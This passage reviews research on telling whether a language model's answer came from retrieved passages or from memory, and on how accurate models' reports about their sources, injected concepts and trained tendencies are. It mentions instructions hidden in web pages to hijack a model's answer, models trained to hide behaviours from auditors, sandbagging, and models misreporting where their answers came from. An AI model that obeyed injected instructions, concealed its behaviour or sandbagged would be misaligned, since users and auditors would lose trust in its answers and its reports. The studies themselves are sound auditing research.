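But this can't explain the result of their experiment, because the NLI model was given the edited passages, which contradicted every claim from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the passages cited for the 35 claims from memory contained the date in the claim, compared with 96.5% for claims from the passages. Comparing the dates would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the NLI model gave the claims from memory a higher average support score (0.33, compared with 0.21). So the experiment mainly shows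 that this checker is bad at detecting wrong dates. A better checker would fix that, but it still couldn't identify the source of an answer when memory and the passage agree.

### What removing passages measures

Another approach is to remove parts of the input and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This is called context attribution. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do it in four steps:

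1. Split the retrieved text into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them and calculate how likely the model is to give its original answer from the rest.
3. Repeat this with at least 32 random selections.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences remain.

If $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, and $v_i$ is 1 when sentence $i$ remains and 0 when it doesn't, the formula is

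$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Each weight $w_i$ is the score for sentence $i$. If a sentence has a weight of 3 and the answer has a 50% probability without it, adding the sentence raises the probability to about 95%. The fitting method (LASSO) sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible for the answer.

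These scores estimate how much a sentence influenced the answer, not whether it supports the answer, so they can identify a sentence the model misread. They can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page to control the model's answer. In tests, the hidden instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

A low score is much harder to interpret. If five passages date the iPhone to 2007, removing one makes little difference, because the model can get the date from the other four. Removing one passage also makes little difference if the model remembers the date. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B's claims with 64 deletions each, and it identified claims from memory with an AUROC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

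Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared the scores from ContextCite and three similar methods before and after training a model on relevant text. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between the passage rankings before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because the passages still support the answer. But if the model no longer needs a passage, the passage has less influence, and a lower score may be correct. The score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the passage is irrelevant. None of the methods' scores could reliably show which information was already in the weights.

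### Comparing probabilities with and without the passages

The most successful methods in *Cited but Unused* compare the model's predictions with and without the retrieved text. One uses entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities of the possible next tokens are:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

The model calculates $H$ at the position of the disputed date, once without the passages and once with them. If the model is unsure without them but confident with them, the date probably came from the passages. If it is confident both times, the date may have come from memory.

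| What the method measures | Average AUROC | Range across the six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in entropy at the disputed value | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.88 |
| A similar comparison over the whole sentence | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Largest effect of removing one passage | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Support according to the NLI model | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Checking one value works better than checking a whole sentence because the other words dilute the signal. But Abbas and colleagues knew which value to check because they had changed it. When they scanned every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers instead, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

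A more basic problem is that this method measures what the model could recall, not what it used. Among the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages, 13% came from memory, compared with 3% of the rest. Being able to recall a fact makes the model more likely to rely on memory, but it usually followed the passages anyway. Within those 220 claims, the AUROC was only 0.65.

None of the methods is accurate enough to label individual answers. If wrongly flagging a sound citation is as bad as missing a false one, at least half the flags have to be right for flagging to be worthwhile. The best result was 45%. More generally, if a missed case is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, the share of correct flags has to exceed

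$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

With $c = 5$, flagging is worthwhile if at least one flag in six is correct. At this value of $c$, flagging 35% of the 14B model's claims would reduce the total loss from errors by 46%. That might suit a law firm that checks sources anyway, but most users would soon ignore warnings on about a third of claims.

The model's internal state may contain better evidence. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes on models completing sentences with an entity's name. They removed the name from the passage if the model could recall it, so that the answer had to come from memory, and left it in otherwise. The probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1 at identifying the answer's source. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording explains only part of the probes' performance.

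These examples are easier than real answers because only one source was available each time. The probe may partly detect whether the name is in the input or familiar to the model. The probe also worked on an existing set of prompts that contradict what a model has learned, which is encouraging. But nobody has labels for the hardest and most common case, in which the model's memory and the passage agree.

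### What an auditor of a commercial product needs

Methods that compare probabilities need access that companies rarely give outsiders. Value substitution needs only the model's answers and control over the retrieved text, so an auditor could use it on a closed product if the operator cooperated. The operator would need to have kept:

- the user's conversation and any hidden instructions
- the searches that the system ran and the results it received
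- the exact text placed in the model's input, including titles, in the original order
- the model version and settings
- the answer, with its citations

A list of web addresses is not enough to show what text the model received, because pages change and the system may have used only a short extract. An outsider without the operator's help could paste the cited pages into the model's input, but this would leave out the hidden instructions and the other search results.

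Logs are also useful without an experiment. If a claim appears nowhere in the retrieved text, the model can't have copied it from there, though it might have misread the text or combined parts of it. Finding the claim in the text shows only that the model could have used it. The logs would also show whether the system ever received a cited web address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) estimates that eight commercial models with search made up 4.8% of the addresses they cited. The figure was 10.7% for two "deep research" products, which run many searches to write a long report. The researchers suspect that these products blend parts of real addresses, but they couldn't check this from outside.

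An operator could also estimate reliance on memory from its logs, without planting anything. *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Carragher, Jha and colleagues, 2025) counts how often a system answers correctly after retrieving the wrong sources. GPT-4o did so for 26% of such questions about images. The measure is rough because many answers were easy to guess, such as colours, numbers, "yes" or "no", and some sources labelled as wrong contained the answer. It also covers only correct answers, so it would not help someone like Holmen.

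Substitution can help trace false claims, such as the life sentence that Google's AI Overview allegedly attributed to James Keene. If Google's log contains a page about the convict he informed on, Google could change that man's sentence on the page to 30 years and generate the summary again. If the new summary gives Keene 30 years, the system was mixing the two men up. If it still gives him a life sentence, the claim probably came from memory or from another page. Google would need the same version of the model and would have to run it many times with both versions of the page, because the wording can vary between runs. Google can't run this test if it deleted the log before Keene complained.

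## How models report whether they used a document

A user who can't see a product's search log can still ask the model whether its answer came from a retrieved page. The reply is a source report, the model's own statement of where an answer came from. In at least one controlled setting, these reports depend on internal states left over from producing the answer, so the model isn't simply inventing them when asked. They can still be inaccurate. In a separate test of eleven leading models, the best scored 0.66 at stating whether a user's suggestion had changed its answer, where 0.5 is chance.

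### The key-value cache

When a model processes a token, each attention sublayer computes two vectors for it, a key and a value. Later tokens use the key to work out how much to attend to that token, and the value is the information they then receive. The token at position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, which the sublayer compares with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that position:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j \qquad\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d}}}$$

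Here $v_j$ is the value of token $j$ and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

After the first layer, a token's cached key and value depend on the text before it as well as on the token itself. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different cached vectors after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow. A later token could therefore get information about the document from the question's cached vectors, without attending to the document itself.

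Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, edited this cache to test three explanations of source reports:

- The model rereads the document when the user asks about the source.
- The model judges its answer against what it can recall. "Tokyo" is not what it would recall as the capital of France, so it reports that the answer came from the document.
- The model reads a trace, i.e. information about the source that processing the question and answer left in the cache.

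### The test questions

The researchers started with 155 facts of eight kinds, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. They wrote seven one-sentence documents for each fact, all with the same number of tokens, so that they could copy cached vectors between runs without shifting any positions. The documents were of four types:

| Document | Answer | Expected report |
| --- | --- | --- |
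| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Knowledge |

The researchers instructed each model to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model had learned, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. After the model answered, they asked it to name its source as either "context" or "knowledge". They tested OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion, with Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning switched off.

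They kept only runs where both the answer and the report matched the table. This was 92% to 100% of runs, except for the smaller OLMo model with irrelevant facts (81% to 82%), which often refused to answer. The filter makes it easier to attribute a changed report to an edit, but it removes the runs with unexpected reports, so the experiment can't measure how accurate source reports are in general. Even an expected report may be wrong, because a model given the Paris sentence could still have answered from memory, and "context" would count as the right report either way.

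### Changing the document after the answer

In one run, the model received the Tokyo sentence and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's cached vectors, or replaced them with those of the sentence about Canada, without changing the vectors for the question and answer. When asked for the source, all four models still reported "context" every time. The model had access to the replacement, because it could quote the new sentence in every eligible run.

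The reverse edit had no effect either. After a model answered "Paris" with the Canada sentence in its input, the researchers replaced that sentence with the one that gives Paris as the capital, and no report changed to "context". With Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 98.4% to 100% of "context" reports stayed the same after the researchers deleted or replaced the document. So rereading the document can't fully explain the reports.

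Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found a similar effect in decisions. In one prompt, the model could cancel an order only if its status was "pending". Li changed the status to "shipped" but updated only the cached vectors of the status, and the model still acted on the old one. Across four model families, those vectors accounted for less than 1% of the decision. Recomputing the vectors of the tokens that followed the status completely reversed the decision, because the model had already stored its conclusion there, especially at punctuation and line breaks.

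However, when an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, updating the status alone was enough, because the model then read the status again. In models that reason before they reply, source reports might likewise depend more on the current document, but Afendulev and colleagues did not test this.

### Transplanting the question and answer

A model can answer "Paris" after either the Paris sentence or the snow sentence, but it reports "context" in one case and "knowledge" in the other. The researchers copied the cached vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other. They did not change the text of the receiving run, including its document.

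Every eligible report then matched the run that the vectors came from, in all four models and in both directions. A model with only a sentence about snow in its input reported that "Paris" came from the document, and a model with the Paris sentence reported that "Paris" came from its own knowledge. Transplants between runs with the same type of document changed nothing. With Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted vectors.

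This is strong evidence for a trace. The answer was "Paris" both before and after the transplant, so the change can't be explained by the model checking the answer against what it can recall. Such checking may still contribute in other cases. When Qwen3-32B had answered "Tokyo", transplanting only the question's vectors from an irrelevant-document run changed just 14% of its reports to "knowledge". Perhaps the implausible answer made the model more likely to report "context", although the answer's own vectors could also have carried part of the trace.

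In three of the four models, the question's vectors alone changed 75% to 100% of reports when both runs had the same answer, while the answer's vectors alone changed at most 3%. Most of the trace therefore seems to exist before the model has written any of its answer. (The "question" here includes the formatting tokens just before the answer, so the model may already have settled on a source by then.)

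### Steering the report

Next, the researchers looked for a direction that would change reports across different facts. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the value vectors $V$ over the question or the answer, and took the mean difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

$$d_{\ell} = \text{mean}\left(\overline{V}_{\ell}^{\,\text{supporting}} - \overline{V}_{\ell}^{\,\text{irrelevant}}\right) \qquad\qquad V_{\ell}' = V_{\ell} \pm \alpha\, d_{\ell}$$

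Adding $d_\ell$ should make the model more likely to report "context", and subtracting it should make "knowledge" more likely. The directions were calculated from some kinds of fact and tested on others, using only the two smaller models.

Steering at $\alpha = 3$ reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports across the four document types. Steering with random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. For example, after the model answered "Tokyo", subtracting the direction made it report "knowledge", but it could still repeat its answer and quote the document.

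A strength of 3 means three times the average natural difference. At a strength of 1, steering reversed between 0% and 43% of reports, depending on the model and document. This invites the objection Che and Li raised about familiarity features, that strong steering may produce effects the direction doesn't normally have.

Another experiment largely answers this objection. Let $u$ be the direction scaled to length 1, $v_R$ a value vector in the recipient and $v_D$ the matching vector in the donor. The researchers transferred only the donor's component along $u$, without enlarging it:

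$$v' = v_R - (v_R \cdot u)\,u + (v_D \cdot u)\,u$$

For example, if $u = (1, 0)$, $v_R = (0, 2)$ and $v_D = (3, 1)$, the result is $(3, 2)$. This edit, together with a similar one to the keys, changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. Copying everything except these components changed only 1.1% and 0%. Leaving out other components that accounted for about as much of the difference between runs still changed at least 94.7% of reports. These directions therefore carry nearly all the information that the transplants transfer, at least between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents.

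### A stored label or a fresh comparison

The transplants show what the report depends on, but not how the model uses that information. The cache might contain something close to a label for the source, or information that the model has to compare with its answer when someone asks.

Models can also be asked whether someone else wrote the start of their answer, and they seem to judge this by comparing the answer with the prompt. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could make this related kind of report. In one run, the model chose its own topic after the prompt "Think of a food". Once the answer was complete, the researchers replaced the prompt's cached vectors with those of a prompt about haggis. The model then reported that someone had written the opening for it, although nobody had. It did so even when they made the swap just before it assessed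 its answer, so it must have compared the prompt's vectors with the answer at that point. Source reports could work the same way, with the model comparing the question's vectors with its answer.

Reports that depend on a model's earlier internal states can also be wrong because of those states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers made Claude Opus 4.1 output an unrelated word after reading a sentence, then asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. When the researchers added a representation of the word to the model's activity on the sentence, it more often called the word intentional and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the representation after the word did not have this effect.

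### Available or used

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the trace may record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. Their main experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because a relevant document was present in every run with a "context" report and absent from every run with a "knowledge" report.

One experiment was designed to separate using a document from having it available. It kept the Tokyo sentence in place and changed the instructions. One version told the model to follow the document, and the other warned that the document might be wrong, so the model answered "Tokyo" or "Paris" with the same document available. Steering the answer's vectors along the direction derived from these two cases changed the model's reported source from "context" to "knowledge" in 72% of OLMo's Tokyo runs and 100% of Qwen's. But the two answers were different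 words, so the direction may partly encode the answer.

They also steered the models along the original direction while the models were answering. With the Tokyo sentence and an instruction to follow it, steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to what the model could recall, such as "Paris". With the opposite instruction, steering towards the document switched 85% and 73% to the document's version. Steering along random directions switched at most 4% of answers, except for OLMo when steered towards the document, where it switched 24%. These results link the direction to the choice of source, but a signal that a relevant document is available would probably affect that choice too.

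Substitution tests could help check a model's reports, since they can identify answers that the model gave from memory despite having a relevant passage. If the model reported "knowledge" for those answers and "context" for the rest, its reports would seem to reflect whether it used the passage.

### How often the reports are right

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured the accuracy of models' reports by testing whether removing information changed their answers. They gave a model a question with a suggested answer, then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model had rejected it, or had adopted it and gave the same answer at least three times without it. They excluded cases where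 the model had adopted the suggestion and gave the same answer exactly twice without it.

Each answer had to end with a line naming any supplied information it depended on, or "none". The score is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{credited} \mid \text{influential}) + P(\text{not credited} \mid \text{non-influential})\right]$$

A model that always credits the suggestion scores 0.5, and so does one that never does. These are some of the results for suggestions from an unsure user:

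| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of these models rarely credited the user, even when the suggestion had changed their answer. With documents, models may more often make the opposite error of crediting a source that did not change their answer. When the suggested answer came from a simulated web search, Qwen3-8B credited the search result in 94% of influential cases but also in 49% of non-influential ones. The figures for Qwen3-14B were 98% and 57%. The reports may therefore partly reflect whether a relevant result was available. However, Zhou and colleagues count a result as non-influential even when the model read the answer from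 it, if the model could also have recalled that answer. Some of the reports in the 49% may therefore be accurate.

Training can make these reports much more accurate. The researchers rewrote the last line of a model's own answers to match the results of the removal test, then fine-tuned the model on them. In four open models, balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning did not have the same benefit. That model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answer. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score on search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either the user or nothing.

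Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take "none" as proof that a model answered from its own knowledge. After the full training, Qwen3-8B still made errors in about one in six responses.

The wording of the question can matter too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept such as "love" while it processed one exchange, then stopped steering and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a text explaining how a model could detect an injection, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. But the same text lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%. The cache can therefore contain information that a model doesn't report, and wording that helps one model report it may make another less accurate. Afendulev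 and colleagues used only one wording for their source question.

### Asking later in the conversation

Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell whether a memory came from perception or imagination. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama models. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a supplied pair or received one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to state whether the second word had been supplied or was its own.

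When asked immediately, the models identified their own words every time. Their accuracy was also mostly close to 100% on supplied words that they had copied correctly. The clearest exception was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, which got only 54% of these right when the steps took place in separate turns.

In the delayed version, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources:

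| | Supplied words identified | Own words identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Told after each trial whether they were right | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Without feedback, overall accuracy was about 57%, not much better than guessing. The models tended to attribute words to the user, although Llama 3.3 70B was much better than the rest at identifying where words came from. Feedback removed this tendency on average but did not improve overall accuracy. The models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

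The words should still have been in the conversation when the models got them wrong. But the researchers left the maximum input length at their software's default, which might have cut off early turns in longer conversations.

This task differs from reporting on a document. Both kinds of word appear in the transcript, whereas a fact recalled from the weights has no source there. Afendulev and colleagues did not test retrieved documents. They also asked for the source immediately, in dialogues of under 300 tokens, so a user who asks after twenty more messages may well get a less reliable report.

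*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called "computational reality monitoring", which does not rely on the model's own report. It compares a model's internal states with and without a passage to detect whether the passage was in the training data. On Wikipedia text, its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.95, but the passages from outside the training data were also newer, which may have raised the score. The researchers note that the method can't certify which source a particular answer used.

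### When the cached state is gone

No study seems to have tested models' reports about their sources after the original cache is gone. Those reports probably depend on what text the model receives.

If the software rebuilds the cache from the whole conversation, including the document, the keys and values should be almost the same as before, and so should the model's report. But a product might save only the question and answer and discard the retrieved pages. The rebuilt vectors for "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris" would then resemble those from a run without a relevant document, and the model would probably report "knowledge" even if it had taken "Paris" from a page.

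The deletion experiment does not contradict this, because Afendulev and colleagues kept the original vectors for the question and answer. Li's results support the inference, because recomputing the tokens that followed an edited word removed the old word's effect on the decision. The report for "Tokyo" is harder to predict, because a model might infer from such a strange answer that there had been a document.

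If a user pastes only an old answer into a new chat and asks where it came from, the model has no access to the original computation and can only judge the text against what it can recall. The same would be true if Holmen asked ChatGPT today why it once described him as a murderer.

An auditor with the complete saved input and the same version of the model could rebuild the original state and ask the model which sources it used, but a substitution test with the same materials would be better evidence.

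## What models can say about their own training data

When a model reports on a document it retrieved, it can use information left in the cache from generating its answer. For training documents, it has only its weights, which contain no list of them. There is decent evidence that models can describe some of the tendencies they learned in training. But they can't name the documents behind a tendency unless the developer built labels into the training, and their statements about what the developer intended are very weak evidence without other records.

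### Where "As an AI language model" comes from

Many chatbots deny having an inner life with some version of "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where models learn this sentence. The study used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, that the developers of two families of small models had published: 34 from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 32 from an OLMo 2 model with one billion. It also covered three later versions of the OLMo model, after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

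At each checkpoint, the model continued 50 prompts 25 times each, which gave about 90,000 continuations in all. The prompts put ten questions, such as "Are you conscious?", in five different ways. One was a plain question, one was a line in a story about a chatbot, and one first told the model that it had no inner life. Šekrst also counted phrases in the training text:

| Training text | "As an AI language model" per billion tokens |
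| --- | --- |
| The Pile, used for Pythia | 0 |
| Dolma, a close substitute for OLMo 2's main corpus | 0.28 |
| Example dialogues for fine-tuning | 2,664 |
| Preference data | 4,907 |

The example dialogues teach a model to imitate good answers. Preference data consists of pairs of answers, and the next stage, preference optimization, trains the model to favour the better one in each pair. (The last count includes both answers, so it doesn't show that the better ones contained the phrase more often.)

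The model's behaviour changed at the same stage. Šekrst compared six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After training on four trillion tokens of ordinary text, OLMo gave "access" 96% of the probability and "feelings" 0.1%, roughly as expected given how often people write "I don't have access". After about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues, the probability of "feelings" was 25%. Preference optimization then cut affirmative answers to the plain questions from 25% to 12%.

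Šekrst had expected models to learn the denial from web pages that quote chatbots. Dolma contains such pages, but the probability of "feelings" stayed low through all four trillion tokens. This is fairly strong evidence that the change happened during fine-tuning. Only retraining without those sentences could show that they caused it, though it is hard to think of a better explanation.

### When a statement counts as evidence

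Šekrst takes two conditions from philosophical work on testimony and on how people refer to themselves. The reference condition is that "I" must refer to the system that produces the statement. The causation condition is that the state described must help produce the statement. One can test the causation condition by asking whether the statement would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt had stayed the same. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails this test because it would sound the same in sunshine.

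Models fail the reference condition before they are trained as assistants. Pythia mostly continued the questions as a human speaker would. The speaker called itself an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all 62 to be accidental. The early OLMo model produced such continuations more often, but 74% of them came from the story prompt, where the chatbot is a character.

The finished OLMo assistant uses "I" to refer to an AI by default, but its answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when asked plainly, but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. Removing the formatting that marks the start of the assistant's turn, which users never see,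 raised affirmative answers to the plain questions from 8% to 32%.

Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the affirmations are evidence about consciousness. That seems right for these models, but they are far smaller than commercial ones. The study also shows only that nobody has demonstrated a causal link, as Šekrst acknowledges. People also learn the words for their feelings from others, but their reports are useful because separate evidence shows that the reports vary with the feelings. A model's report could be useful in the same way if researchers identified an internal state independently of the report, changed that state, and found that the report changed to match. Some studies since 2024 have come close to doing this.

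### Reporting a trained tendency

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways and then asked the models to describe themselves. The training contained no examples of such descriptions. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments while training only a tiny addition to one layer:

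| Trained behaviour | Answers that matched it |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing risky gambles over safe payments | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" without saying it first | 66% |
| The same with "spring" | 56% |

The questions included "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The models' answers meet the causation condition in a basic sense, since the training that changed the behaviour also changed the answers.

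The mechanism may be very simple, though. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed vector to the original model's activity. A vector that makes a model favour gambles might also make the word "risk" more likely in any answer, even if the model represents nothing about itself. The vectors for gambling and insecure code also had little in common, and using either one for the other task produced matching answers only 10% to 22% of the time. This looks more like a separate side effect of each kind of training than a general ability to inspect what training has done.

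*Looking Inward* (2024) reports that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that its predictions changed when researchers changed the behaviour. The data alone therefore can't explain its accuracy.

Models can also describe tendencies they were trained to hide, but they need additional training to do so. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any of the copies describe its behaviour when asked. They wanted to know whether the adapter would also work on behaviours that were not in its training data.

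The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess them. Another language model investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool. This is a good result for an auditor who wants leads, but because it allows ten guesses, it is a poor guide to whether any single statement is true.

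In a test on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on evaluations, two models trained to sandbag described something like it in 33% of their answers when using the adapter. Comparable models without that training did so in 16% of theirs. One such answer would therefore only about double the odds that a model was sandbagging.

In all these studies, researchers had chosen the behaviour and trained it in, but real training also changes behaviour by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) took 213 fine-tuned models from a public website, measured how their responses to 1,523 harmful requests differed from those of the original models, and trained adapters to describe the differences. The adapters worked to some extent on new models and new kinds of harm. This setting is closer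 to what an auditor faces, but the adapters were trained to report whether a model had become safer or riskier, without any information about why.

### Detecting a planted concept

The most direct test of the causation condition is to put something into a model's internal state and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought, steered them towards a concept such as "poetry", and asked whether they noticed an injected thought.

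An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement can't explain the result.

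This is good evidence that a model's statement about its state can depend on that state. But the successful answers also contained details nobody could check, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense". When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined where this ability comes from. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, fine-tuning on example dialogues produced many false reports of injections. Preference optimization was the first stage after which the model made almost no false reports and still detected some real injections. In Šekrst's smaller OLMo model, the same kind of training made the model affirm an inner life less often. Training a model to deny things by default may therefore also make its remaining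 "yes" answers more informative, although the two studies addressed very different questions.

A model may also deny by default something it could report. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, features that respond to an injection suppress other features that produce the usual "no". Removing the model's general tendency to refuse raised detection from 11% to 64% and false reports from 0% to 7%. In the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied, internal activity showed clear signs of detection, but these weakened in the last layers and the model denied any injection. These results support Šekrst's view that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation.

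### Why documents are harder to report than tendencies

Questions can bring out a model's tendencies because those tendencies are part of how its current weights work. But the weights may not show which training documents caused a tendency, since different documents can produce almost the same weights.

In one test, Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of the nine gave descriptions that revealed their willingness to help with harmful requests in at least one of five runs. None mentioned the cipher, although the training prompts named it. The models could therefore report an effect of the training data but not an obvious fact about its contents. The researchers attribute the omission to the training, which taught the models to produce the assistant's messages but not the user's.

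Training leaves some information in a model about when it learned about an entity. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with meaningless strings and fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions about them. The model learned about some of the people in a first stage and the rest in a second. The researchers then trained it to name the stage for some of the people and tested it on the others. It was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the model must have used something left by the order of training.

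The information about individual training examples was much weaker. In another experiment, both training stages covered every person but used different questions. Probes identified the stage containing a given question only about 60% of the time, and their accuracy fell to chance after further training on all the data mixed. In a similar test using people instead of questions, probes still did better than chance after the mixed training. A developer might therefore be able to train a model to report roughly how recently it learned about Holmen, but probably not which page it learned from.

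### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can label training documents so that a model can learn to cite them. Khalifa and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then used questions about half of the documents to teach it to cite identifiers.

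The model ranked the right document first for 47.3% of its correct answers to questions about the other half. Surnames in the questions could have helped it guess, but when the identifiers were random numbers, it still ranked the right document first for 39.8%. That rate is too high to be luck with so many documents to choose from, so a model can learn to name a particular document.

The best results, though, came from repeating the identifier after every sentence, which made the training text about 80% longer. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document worked poorly unless the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from copies with the sentences shuffled, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would cite for a widely repeated fact like Mandelbrot's birthplace.

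DebugLM, from Mo and colleagues, labels whole datasets instead. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ from a dataset $s$, and the model trains on it in two forms. In the ordinary form, it learns to produce $y$ after $x$. In the other, the prompt starts with a special debug marker $d$, and the model learns to produce $y$ followed by the dataset's tag $z_s$:

$$\text{loss} = L(y \mid x) + \beta\, L(y, z_s \mid d, x)$$

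Here $L$ is the usual next-token prediction error, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the tagged form. After training, users see normal answers, and a developer who adds the marker also gets a tag.

The researchers trained two models with eight billion parameters on five datasets. These covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time on average:

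| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate classifier that reads only the answer | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Search for the training answer closest in meaning | 90.9% | 91.7% |

The one-billion-parameter classifier had no access to the larger model's internal state, yet it scored slightly higher, which is a problem for DebugLM's interpretation. The five datasets are so different that a model could choose the tag from the topic and style of the text, without any information about what it had drawn on.

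Mo and colleagues tried to rule this out by turning two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, so that each answer was a single letter. DebugLM still performed well, while the performance of the methods that read only the answer fell sharply. But DebugLM also had the question as input, and a fair comparison would have given the classifier the question too.

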